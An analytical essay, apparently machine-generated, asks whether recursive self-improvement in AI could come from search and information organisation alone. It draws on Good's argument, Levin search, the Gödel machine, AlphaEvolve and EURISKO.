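# Whether recursive self-improvement needs more than search and the organisation of information

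## The question and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to improve itself or its successor, and the improved system is then better at making the next improvement. It matters to forecasters because it might speed up as it goes. The question is what the process would need to start. One view is that a system able to find, link and summarise what people have written, at the scale of the web and the scientific literature, would have enough to build a better version of itself. The opposing view is that it would also need other abilities, such as running experiments or telling a good idea from a bad one.

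If organising information were enough for recursive self-improvement, search companies would already have the main thing it needs. Google's founders described their mission as organising the world's information, and in a 2000 interview published in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, Sergey Brin said the company's index held over a billion documents. A forecaster who thinks organisation is enough should track the size of the collection and the quality of the index, and should be a little puzzled that a quarter of a century of indexing has not started recursive self-improvement. This does not refute the view, because the search engine of 2000 matched pages to queries but could not read them, whereas the systems of the 2020s do something much closer to reading.

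### Good's argument

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

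The first design step follows from the definition, but the explosion follows only if we also assume that each new machine can find another improvement worth having and that the improvements do not shrink to nothing. The argument also begins with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so it cannot settle whether a weaker system, such as a search system, could start the process.

Good began with a less intelligent machine in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. They would educate the baby Newton, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. It would acquire recorded knowledge through this teaching but would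 have to use its own intelligence to produce the design.

The same essay considers that machines might hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval" and for other work that combines a little intelligence with an immense store of information. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. If one did, he still expected these machines to transform scientific research and trading methods, but he looked mainly to specially bred human geniuses to set off the explosion. So Good, who made the original argument, had considered something like a search machine and did not count on it as the trigger. His authority on this is limited, since he also guessed that the whole sequence would happen in 1978.

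Discussions of "self-improving AI" often conflate three things. The first is better performance, whatever its cause. Google's search results were better than its rivals' because two graduate students had found a better way to rank pages, and the search engine had no part in finding it. The second is self-improvement, in which a system makes a lasting change to itself that raises its performance. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which a system becomes better at improving itself.

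The boundary between the last two is not always sharp. Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which the laboratory DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It used no human games, played itself millions of times and eventually beat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Each stronger player gave the next one better games to learn from, which formed a kind of loop. But the loop ran inside a learning procedure that DeepMind's engineers had written, and skill at Go did not enable the program to write a better procedure.

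Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, use human history to distinguish recursive self-improvement from other self-improvement. People pass knowledge and infrastructure down the generations, and each generation can do more than the last. The contributors count this as self-improvement but not as recursive, because human brains have stayed the same for about fifty thousand years. They add that true recursion would make each step yield "exponentially more" than the one before. The definition does not require that, because an improvement can make the next one easier even as the gains shrink. The human example is also open to dispute. Writing and mathematics have made people better at finding things out without changing the brain, and whether that counts as recursive depends on whether the "system" is a brain or a civilisation with its libraries.

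The definition includes "or its successor" because AI developers mostly train new models instead of having old ones rewrite themselves. Good wrote about machines designing other machines. He discussed direct self-modification only for the case of a machine that refused to design its own replacement, which he said could acquire new equipment and thereby improve itself beyond recognition. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the field had not reached self-improving AI. He described its stage, in words that Scientific American reprinted, as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

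### Search engines and language models

A search engine works in three stages. First, it crawls the web, using a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. It then builds an index, a table that lists the pages on which each word occurs, so that it doesn't have to reread the web for every query. Finally, it ranks the matching pages. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, told the Academy of Achievement that he began collecting links in late 1995 with no search engine in mind. He reversed the links so that he could find which pages linked to a given page. About 10,000 pages linked to Stanford's home page and he could show only ten, so he used the links to decide their order. Earlier search engines had answered the query "Stanford" with more or less random pages that mentioned the word.

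Good had worked out much of the logic of ranking three decades before. In his 1965 paper a library customer offers some index terms, and an ideal system returns documents in descending order of the probability that each is the one the customer wants. It stops at, say, the tenth document, or once the probabilities add up to more than 0.95. In Good's notation, slightly simplified:

log P(D | W₁ · W₂ · … · Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁ · W₂ · … · Wₘ)

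Here D stands for the hypothesis that a given document is the one sought, the Ws are the index terms, and I is the amount of information that the terms provide about D. The first term on the right measures how likely the document was to be wanted before anyone typed a query, and one can think of Page's link ranking as a way of estimating it. The second measures how well the document fits the query. The formula measures only the document's relevance, not whether it is true or whether a machine built to its instructions would work.

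A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text. They have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to reduce its errors. Training leaves traces of the text in the weights, but no index of documents that the model can consult. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and the model works on its context, the text in front of it at the time. *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini had a context window of a million tokens in December 2025. Developers also build a scaffold around the model, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it carry out tasks.

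One of those tools can be a search engine. Google combined the two in May 2025, when it added a mode to its search page in which Gemini answers in ordinary language instead of listing links. Since one product can now be both a search engine and an AI, it is more useful to ask which abilities produce the improvement than whether "a search engine" or "an AI" could improve itself. Under these definitions, looking up a fact is not by itself self-improvement, because the fact is lost from the context when the session ends unless something writes it into the weights or the scaffold.

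### Where the affirmative view comes from

People who think search leads to self-improving AI can cite three well-known remarks, all of which are more guarded in context than they sound when quoted alone.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, visited Google in October 2005. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) reported that one of his hosts told him after his talk that Google was not scanning books for people to read: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson did not name the host, though by the following year Taylor, in *Google Is God*, a magazine piece about Google's imagined future, was calling the host "an engineer". The remark identifies the intended reader but not what the reading would lead to.

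In the essay, Dyson himself saw a search engine as a map that lets people reach an item by its content, whereas an ordinary computer needs the item's exact address in memory. He called this a big leap forward but ranked it below von Neumann's step of 1945, which put data and instructions into the same memory and so broke the distinction between "numbers that mean things and numbers that do things". He thought the next revolution would begin when code started "doing things with the results", so he was predicting that it would take search plus something else. Years later, talking about his book of the same title in Penguin Random House's *George Dyson*, he recalled having seen in 2005 that Google was building "a true artificial intelligence", a much firmer claim than the one in the essay.

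Page made the remark in the 2000 interview. When asked where he would go next, he said that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google". This search engine would understand everything on the web, understand exactly what the user wanted and return the right thing. It could answer any question, he said, "because almost everything is on the Web, right?" He added that Google was nowhere near this but could get closer incrementally. A quarter of a century later, Quiroz-Gutierrez judged that Gemini might be close.

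But Page was describing a machine that answers questions, and a machine could answer every question put to it without altering itself. He also thought perfect search would depend on intelligence, which reverses the dependence in the affirmative view. Search Engine Land's *On Google’s 21st birthday, a look back in time* reprints an early interview in which he explained that to do the best job search "requires artificial intelligence". O'Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence* records that he told an audience at Stanford in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". In these remarks he did not say whether perfecting search would produce that intelligence.

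The third remark is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted on a page at organism.earth. Bostrom considers the "seemingly more fanciful idea" that the internet might one day wake up. He finds it "at least conceivable" that a web-based cognitive system with computing power and every other resource for explosive growth, "save for one crucial ingredient", could suddenly become superintelligent once somebody added the missing part. He doesn't name the ingredient in this sentence. The remark somewhat supports the idea that a web of organised information could get most of the way to superintelligence, but it also presupposes that such a web would need something more.

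The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest to the full claim when he suggested that a program able to upgrade its own code would emerge from Google-like data mining, not from a robotics laboratory. The suggestion comes second-hand from Taylor's piece, which is mostly fiction with footnotes to real interviews and gives no argument for it.

### The argument in six premises

Since none of these remarks sets out the reasoning, it has to be reconstructed. The affirmative case seems to need at least the following:

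1. The written record already contains most of what a builder of better AI systems needs.
2. A system can derive improvements by recombining that material.
3. The system can tell which of its proposals are improvements.
4. It can put them into effect in itself, or in its successor.
5. It can do so without outside direction.
6. Each round of improvement makes the next one easier.

Page and Dyson both come close to asserting the first premise. Page said that almost everything was already on the web, and Dyson wrote of Google that "All the answers in the known universe are there". If the second premise is false, the system can build only what somebody has already described, and can't use that information to produce new designs.

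The third and fourth premises turn a proposal into an improvement, and together with the second they would give a single round of self-improvement. The sixth makes the process recursive. Unlike the others, the fifth isn't needed for recursive self-improvement, because the definition requires only that the system help. A laboratory whose staff chose every project could still be part of a recursive process if each model made the staff faster at building the next. The fifth premise supports the stronger claim that the system could improve itself recursively without human help.

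Béchard's account of the models of late 2025 puts the difficulty around the third and fifth premises. People still had to set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes counted as genuine progress. He also says the models could absorb and manipulate more text than any person could, which is the part of the work closest to search.

Most of the dispute is about whether the middle premises describe anything that a search system does. Judging a proposal and carrying it out seem to require more than finding and organising information. A defender can reply that they are the same activity, because judging a proposal means looking up what happened when others tried something like it, and carrying it out means following recorded instructions. This reply has some force, since a good deal of engineering judgement is knowing what has failed before, but it is weakest where nobody has tried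 anything similar.

### Alone, in human hands, or as a part

How much the affirmative case has to prove depends on what it means to say that search could start the process. "Search" here means looking things up in a store, not exploring possibilities that nobody has recorded. The boldest reading is that a search system could start the process alone, with a crawler, an index, a ranking method and perhaps a program that writes summaries. All six premises would then have to be true of that system on its own. On this reading, search companies would already have the main ingredient. It is also the hardest reading to defend, because ranking by relevance does not test anything and an index does not edit the program that built it.

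The question matters much less if people use the system. They supply the judgement, action and direction, and the search system saves them time. The engineer Douglas Engelbart built a research programme on a similar hope in the 1960s. With people involved, the claim is almost certainly already true in a weak sense, since engineers who work on search engines presumably use them to look things up. The interesting questions are then how much faster the next improvement comes because of the last one, and whether people remain the bottleneck.

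The remaining possibility is that search is one component of a larger system, as Good imagined in 1965. His ultraintelligent machine was to have "a multimillion dollar information-retrieval installation" at its disposal, which would be large and comparatively slow and would add little to the total cost. He treated human recall as a special case of retrieval and thought that simulating human methods of recall would be a big step toward ultraintelligence. But he also held that the greatest mental achievements "depend on more than memory". In chess, for example, a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which Good called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions, so that a program could not win by memorising openings.

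Under the component reading, search can be necessary without being sufficient, and the two claims need separate tests. One could test whether retrieval is necessary by removing it from a system that is improving itself and seeing whether the improvement stops. Testing whether it is the missing piece would mean adding it to a system that has everything else. Bostrom's image of a last ingredient dropped into a cauldron makes the two easy to confuse. The part that arrives last will look like the cause even if all the parts were needed, and retrieval on the scale of the web arrived early.

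## Search: looking things up and exploring possibilities

The word "search" covers two activities that work quite differently. Retrieval finds items that are already in a store, such as a library or an index of the web. Candidate search generates possibilities, such as chess moves, proofs or programs, and tests them, whether or not anyone has written them down before. Because English uses one word for both, people can easily infer from "Google is very good at search" that "search could build a better AI".

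Whether search could start recursive self-improvement depends on whether "search" means exploring possibilities or looking things up. Computer scientists have shown that exploring possibilities could in principle find improvements without a library, given a suitable test and an impractically large amount of computing time. There is no such result for looking things up, because it can return only what the library already contains.

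### Four systems that search

A library catalogue only retrieves. Given a title, an author or a subject, it returns a place on the shelf. A better catalogue won't help if nobody has written the book. A reader may still make a discovery by combining the contents of two books whose authors had never heard of each other, but the catalogue doesn't do the combining.

A chess program mostly does candidate search. It generates the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It then estimates how good each resulting position is and plays the move with the best outcome that the opponent can't prevent. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 possible lines of play over the next four moves (two by each side). By the middle of a game, most of the positions these lead to have never occurred in a recorded game.

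Chess programs also retrieve, from books of openings and tables of endgames. Good's "hollow victory" by a stored opening trap was a win by retrieval. Endgame tables involve both search and retrieval. Programmers made them by working through every position with a few pieces left and storing the results, so a program can now look up an answer that once took a huge candidate search. Retrieval differs from search in that somebody has already done the work and kept the answer.

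A theorem prover starts from axioms and applies rules of inference until it reaches the statement it is meant to prove. Schmidhuber (2003) notes in *Gödel Machines* that a brute-force prover, which generates all proofs in order of size, takes time exponential in the size of the proof. A library of theorems that others have already proved reduces this time, because the prover can cite a result in one step instead of deriving it again.

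Neural architecture search comes closest to the question of self-improvement, because its candidates are AI systems. A program picks a design for a neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. It trains the network, measures its accuracy on data held back from training, and uses the score to choose the next design. It can find a network that no paper describes. But engineers decide in advance which designs the program can consider, and getting better at recognising pictures does not make a network better at designing networks. Wen (2026) makes the general point that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that relates the subject to program search and automated machine learning.

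Retrieval is useful only when the store holds information about which items are worth finding. A list of all strings of 50 bits contains every 50-bit program, including any that would improve an AI system, but it doesn't mark the ones that work. Somebody would have to test them one by one, which is candidate search. So retrieval and candidate search are still different, even though a list of every possible program is also a store.

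### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The method tries every possible program and gives the short ones more time. An L-bit program gets about 2^-L of the running time, so a 10-bit program gets about one step in a thousand. The method has to divide its time among the programs because some run forever and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones.

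*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out a version that runs on an ordinary computer, one program after another:

1. Set a time budget t of two steps.
2. Take every program whose length L is at most log₂ t, from the shortest to the longest. Run each for at most t × 2^-L steps and check its output.
3. If no output passes the check, double t and go back to step 2.

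Suppose a program of L bits solves the problem in r steps, including the check. Its turn is long enough once t reaches r × 2^L, and because t doubles each round, its final value is less than twice that. If no program is the beginning of another, their shares add up to at most one, so each round takes at most t steps. All the rounds together then take less than twice the final value of t, so the total is below 4 × 2^L × r steps.

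The factor 2^L depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* therefore describes the method as having the optimal order of complexity. However large the problem, the method is slower than the best program by at most a fixed factor. This is the main theoretical argument for candidate search. A better AI design is also a program, so if there were a fast and reliable test of whether one design is better than another, Levin's method would eventually find a better one without looking anything up.

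*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that Levin search is effective only if proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Checking a new way of training a language model may require a training run that takes weeks.

The fixed factor is a bigger problem. Schmidhuber says it is typically far more than 10^1000. A factor of 10^1000 corresponds to a program of about 3,300 bits, or about 415 characters at eight bits each, which is the length of a short paragraph. Most useful software is much longer.

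Levin search also does not get better at searching. Its rule for allocating time is fixed, as Schmidhuber stresses, and even after solving a million problems it would start the next one from scratch. It might find a better AI system, but someone would have to use that system to run the next search before the process became recursive.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, to remove this last limitation. The machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the costs of its actions and whatever its designers know about its environment. Finally, it has a utility function, typically the total reward that it can expect over the rest of its life:

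u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value, given the state of the machine and its environment. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite of the machine's code and an attempted proof about that rewrite. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

u(make this rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

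When the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the unchanged machine might do later, including finding an even better rewrite. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it, provided the axioms are consistent and correct. Schmidhuber uses this to show that each rewrite is the best available choice relative to the axioms and the utility function, not just a local improvement.

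A Gödel machine could satisfy the definition of recursive self-improvement. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this saves more time than the change takes, and the faster proof searcher would then find the next rewrite sooner. This uses no corpus, so only the version of recursive self-improvement that relies on retrieval needs the premise that the written record already contains most of what a builder needs.

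But nothing guarantees that a worthwhile rewrite has a proof, or that the machine will find the proof within its lifetime. It has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove worthwhile, and Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Few advances in machine learning come with a proof, either. Researchers find out whether a new training method works by trying it, and nobody knows how to write axioms about language and the world from which the result would follow.

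The machine's initial search also takes a lot of computation, because its first proof searcher applies Levin's method to programs that write proofs. To reduce this computation, Schmidhuber has the machine store the proof-writing programs that succeed. On each new task, it spends half its time on candidates that begin with the most recently stored program and half on fresh candidates, which may also use stored programs. If the old solutions are useless, the search slows by only a bounded factor. So even this design, which starts without a library, builds one from its own results and retrieves from it.

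### What recorded knowledge is worth

Recorded knowledge can shorten a search. Suppose that the improvement a system needs is a 50-bit program. A blind search for it would take about 2^50, or 10^15, tests. If recorded knowledge supplies 40 of the bits, for instance by describing a design that leaves only ten yes-or-no choices open, the number falls to 2^10, or 1,024. The time saved depends on how long each test takes.

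| Bits still unknown | Candidates | At a billion tests a second | At one test a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 10^15 | 13 days | 3 trillion years |
| 30 | about 10^9 | 1 second | 3 million years |
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second | 2.8 years |

AI research is often closer to the last column, because testing a candidate can mean training a model. In that column, 200 machines with the 40 bits could finish an otherwise hopeless task in under a week.

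Organised knowledge and candidate search can therefore partly replace each other, but computing power must double to make up for each missing bit. A fact that settles ten bits helps as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power. This is a good reason to expect any practical self-improving system to use existing research.

It is natural to wonder whether a really clever piece of knowledge could do better than one bit for one bit. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, a single-author preprint, proves that under certain conditions it can't. The result concerns searches that learn about a candidate program only from its score. Slightly simplified, it is:

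K(knowledge) + log₂(candidates left to test) ≥ c × K(s) − O(log N)

K(knowledge) is the number of bits needed to describe the structure built into the search. K(s) is the length of the shortest program that generates the target sequence s, and N is the length of s. The constant c is slightly below one (0.995 in Silva's main case), and the last term grows slowly with N.

The theorem applies only if there is a single correct program, as complex as the whole space of candidates, and the score shows only whether a candidate reproduces the target exactly. The last term could also matter a lot at 50 bits, so the theorem supports the example's general shape more than its exact figures.

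Real searches escape the worst case in two ways, one of which is to use a score that reflects partial progress. Silva describes a family of problems with k hidden binary choices. If the score improves whenever a single choice is corrected, the best search takes 1 + k/2 tests on average. If it improves only when all the choices are correct, the search takes (2^k + 1)/2. For 20 choices, that is 11 tests compared with about 524,000, even though the number of unknown bits is the same.

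The other way to avoid a full search is to work out the answer from the structure of the problem. In the harder version of Silva's example, a method that looks at the first term of the target sequence can calculate each hidden choice with a few arithmetic operations. This resembles what people usually mean by reasoning, and is neither retrieval nor trial and error. However, Silva proves that his own program's shortcut of this kind misses some solutions that a full search would find. If certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers assume, every fast method will also miss some solutions.

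Silva's program combines search with shortcuts and uses no outside solver or previously found programs. It found programs that generate 2,383 of 3,914 number sequences, but many of these were duplicates, and it covered only 606 of the 2,095 distinct targets. Candidate search can therefore find working programs from very little starting material, as long as the programs are small. Search becomes harder when a program builds on its own discoveries. In *Discovery Systems*, a paper on AM, EURISKO and related programs, Haase (1987) observed that the space of possible concepts then grows exponentially with the number of cycles, so the programs need rules of thumb to decide which parts to explore.

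The 50-bit example also shows a problem with relying on retrieval alone. If the record supplied all 50 bits, somebody would already have described the improvement, and the system would only have to copy it. A backlog of such improvements may well exist, and working through it would be valuable. Once it ran out, the record would not supply all the bits for any further improvement, and someone or something would have to find the rest by testing candidates.

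### Where language models fall

A language model's next-token predictions together assign a probability to every possible text, including every possible program, though the model on its own neither looks things up nor tests anything. Levin search can use such probabilities to divide its time among programs. In Schmidhuber's formulation, each program q gets a share P(q) of the time, where P is the searcher's initial bias. *The New AI* notes that P could be based on program length or on a probabilistic grammar.

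A language model trained on the world's code is a far better-informed P. If it gives a working program a probability of 1 in 1,024, we should expect to find that program after about a thousand samples, even if it is thousands of bits long. In the terms of the example, the model has supplied all but ten of the bits, using what it learned from existing code.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, and Henry Farrell, a political scientist, would put language models closer to the library catalogue. With Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, they argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies like writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use what others have found out, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents in the making. On this view, people make the discoveries by acting on the world and seeing what happens. Asking whether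 a language model could start recursive self-improvement would then be rather like asking whether a very good library could.

This view fits the way developers first train a model, which rewards it for matching what people wrote rather than for being right about the world. The usual reply is that matching text well enough requires more than a store of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel, where a reader has to work out who did it to predict the name the detective is about to announce. Arithmetic is a simpler example. Most multiplications of two ten-digit numbers appear nowhere on the web, so a model that reliably predicts the answers must be doing something equivalent to multiplying.

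The reply is right about what near-perfect prediction would require, but it doesn't show what any particular model has learned. A model can greatly reduce its errors with shortcuts that fall short of reasoning.

By 2026 the argument about predicting text had also become somewhat dated, because developers no longer rely on prediction alone. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in an important part of Gemini's training, the model generates its own data and explores possible solutions to discover strategies absent from human data. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, added that human data remains the anchor that keeps the models useful. So Google trains Gemini partly by having it search through candidate solutions, as well as on human data.

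Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) describes a November 2026 result in which Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI used teams of Gemini 4 agents to find versions of known quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. The agents wrote the programs and the proofs that the programs worked. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, verified the proofs. The estimated resource requirements fell by factors of 2.49 to 290, depending on the task.

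Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) describes how the teams of AI agents worked. An idea had to pass the proof checker Lean before it could enter a shared notebook, and every four hours agents from each team met in a virtual conference to compare proposals. The agents filled the notebook by searching for candidate ideas, and could then look up the ones that had passed.

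These results count against the idea that a system built around a language model can only pass on what people have already written. The agents beat the researchers' reference circuits, which they would not have done if the more efficient versions had already been on record. The results count less clearly against Gopnik and Farrell, who could reply that Lean checked the work and people chose the problems. According to Infobae, which found no mention of independent evaluation, the researchers credited their own knowledge of quantum algorithms as well as the design of the teams. But a proof checker can only accept or reject what it is given. Blind generation would almost never produce long programs and proofs that pass, so the model was supplying most of the information.

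### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented mixture of the two kinds of search is AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from the same laboratory. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system, which uses Gemini models to write and improve algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data. The paper lists what a person must provide before AlphaEvolve starts its repeating loop: instructions for the task, initial code and an evaluator that scores new code.

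1. It draws earlier programs from a database and assembles them into a prompt.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer and better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, which deliberately keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

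Drawing programs from the database is retrieval, though the system filled the database itself. Gemini also uses what it learned from text during training. The rest is a search through candidate programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this search as divided between a generator that mutates the better programs and an evaluator that the user typically provides.

Google used several of the results in its own computing. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It sped up one of the core operations in Gemini's architecture by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It made an implementation of FlashAttention, another operation language models depend on, up to 32.5% faster. It also proposed a simplification to a circuit in one of Google's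 AI chips. All of these figures are Google's own.

Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, the 1% cut in training time is a case of a system helping to improve its successor. The gain is small, as a 100-day training run would end one day sooner. The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms* reports DeepMind's claim that the gains can also be distilled back into the language models, but gives no measured result.

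AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a system is looking up a solution or exploring possibilities. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. The rediscoveries are weak evidence of exploration, because the known solutions may have been in Gemini's training text. The improvements are better evidence. They include a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method, from 1969, needs 49.

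Znews' *Google gây sốc* reports five results on Ramsey numbers that are even clearer examples, because retrieval could not have returned them. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest size of party that must include either three people who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 60 to 61, which amounts to finding a party of 60 with neither group. It raised four other bounds by one each, and the old records had stood for 6 to 20 years.

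A party of 60 people contains 1,770 pairs, and each pair may or may not know each other, so a blind search would have 2^1770 possibilities to check. AlphaEvolve instead searched for programs that construct such parties, and a program can be much shorter than the thing it constructs. Qubit's *Hatékonyabbá tette a Google szervereit az AlphaEvolve* (2025) reprinted comments made that year by Jakob Moosbauer, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, who said that the approach was widely applicable because it looked for algorithms that produce solutions rather than the solutions themselves.

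Because the system depends on an evaluator, it only works on problems where a computer can score the answer, and writing a good scoring rule can be most of the work. Google DeepMind said that it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until it guided the system to valid solutions. Silva's example of the 20 hidden choices suggests why this effort was worthwhile, since the same search can take 11 tests or half a million depending on what the score reveals. People add information to the search when they improve the scoring, and this contribution is easy to overlook when the machine gets the credit.

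AlphaEvolve's method does not seem to depend on anything unique to Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, although its developers could not compare the two using equal amounts of computing power.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that engineers now routinely use AlphaEvolve in designing the next generation of AI chips. In two days it found better policies for managing cache memory, a task that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. In July 2026 Google made the system available to all its cloud customers, who still supply a baseline algorithm and the goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

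By late November 2026 Google DeepMind was applying candidate search to Gemini more directly. GoogleWatchBlog reports that in parts of the research process, models test hypotheses by building, training and evaluating trial models, and that AI agents control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini. This looks like neural architecture search, except that a language model trained on the research literature can propose changes that no engineer listed in advance.

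*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu, who has an obvious interest in saying so, credits this self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) says the lab has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control. Kavukcuoglu also says that full recursive self-improvement is still far away.

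## Whether recorded knowledge is enough

AlphaEvolve and Google's other recent systems combine a large store of knowledge with a search for new candidate solutions, so their successes don't show how much the knowledge contributes. Some older programs come closer to separating the two. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed from about 1976 to 1983, could rewrite its own rules but contained very little knowledge. Lenat then spent the rest of his career on Cyc, which contained a great deal of knowledge but had little ability to change itself. NELL, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, extracted information from the web for years and retrained itself on it.

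These programs test the first premise of the affirmative case, that the written record already contains most of what someone needs to build better AI systems. If that is true and progress is limited mainly by knowledge, EURISKO should have stalled for lack of facts, and Cyc and NELL should have got further.

### AM and EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctoral dissertation. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how AM worked. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for modifying and combining concepts. The program soon arrived at the natural numbers and then at addition and multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another was to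 look at extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, but adding some new ones by hand raised the share only slightly. He then thought of letting the program improve its own heuristics.

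Lenat (1983) gave heuristics in *EURISKO* the same form as any other concept, a record with named slots. One slot holds a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant to the task, another holds a slower test of whether it is, and others hold the actions to take. A slot called Worth holds a score from 0 to 1,000. Because heuristics are concepts, other heuristics can modify them, and the heuristics that do the modifying can be modified in the same way.

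Lenat follows one heuristic, H12, through an attempted revision:

1. EURISKO had used H12 many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a long record of success, so the program put "generalise H12" on its list of tasks.
2. When the program reached this task, a further heuristic found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. It replaced AND with OR, which gave a new version, H12′.
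3. H12′ passed its quick test much more often, but it passed the slower test no more often than before. Nor did the quick test run noticeably faster, so the change had gained nothing.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have ruled it out. One forbade replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another forbade generalising a quick test at all.
5. Most of these prohibitions were likely to be too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and kept a record of how it performed. In the end it kept the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of the one about quick tests.

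H12 itself did not change, but EURISKO had gained a rule for revising rules, which would prevent similar mistakes later. This is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement, and the program did it without consulting any corpus.

### The Traveller fleet

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could include up to 100 ships, so nobody could try all the designs. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, such as Armor and Meson Gun, along with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from. The program varied the fleet, simulated battles between the variants, and looked for rules that would have picked the winner.

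Over some 10,000 battles, the designs moved towards large numbers of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. EURISKO also found a general rule that the right choice in a Traveller design is nearly always near, but not at, an extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships. In a typical tournament battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed about 5 of the enemy's 20. After five exchanges, it had about 46 ships left and the enemy had none.

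EURISKO's fleet won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. Johnson reports that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if Lenat won a third time.

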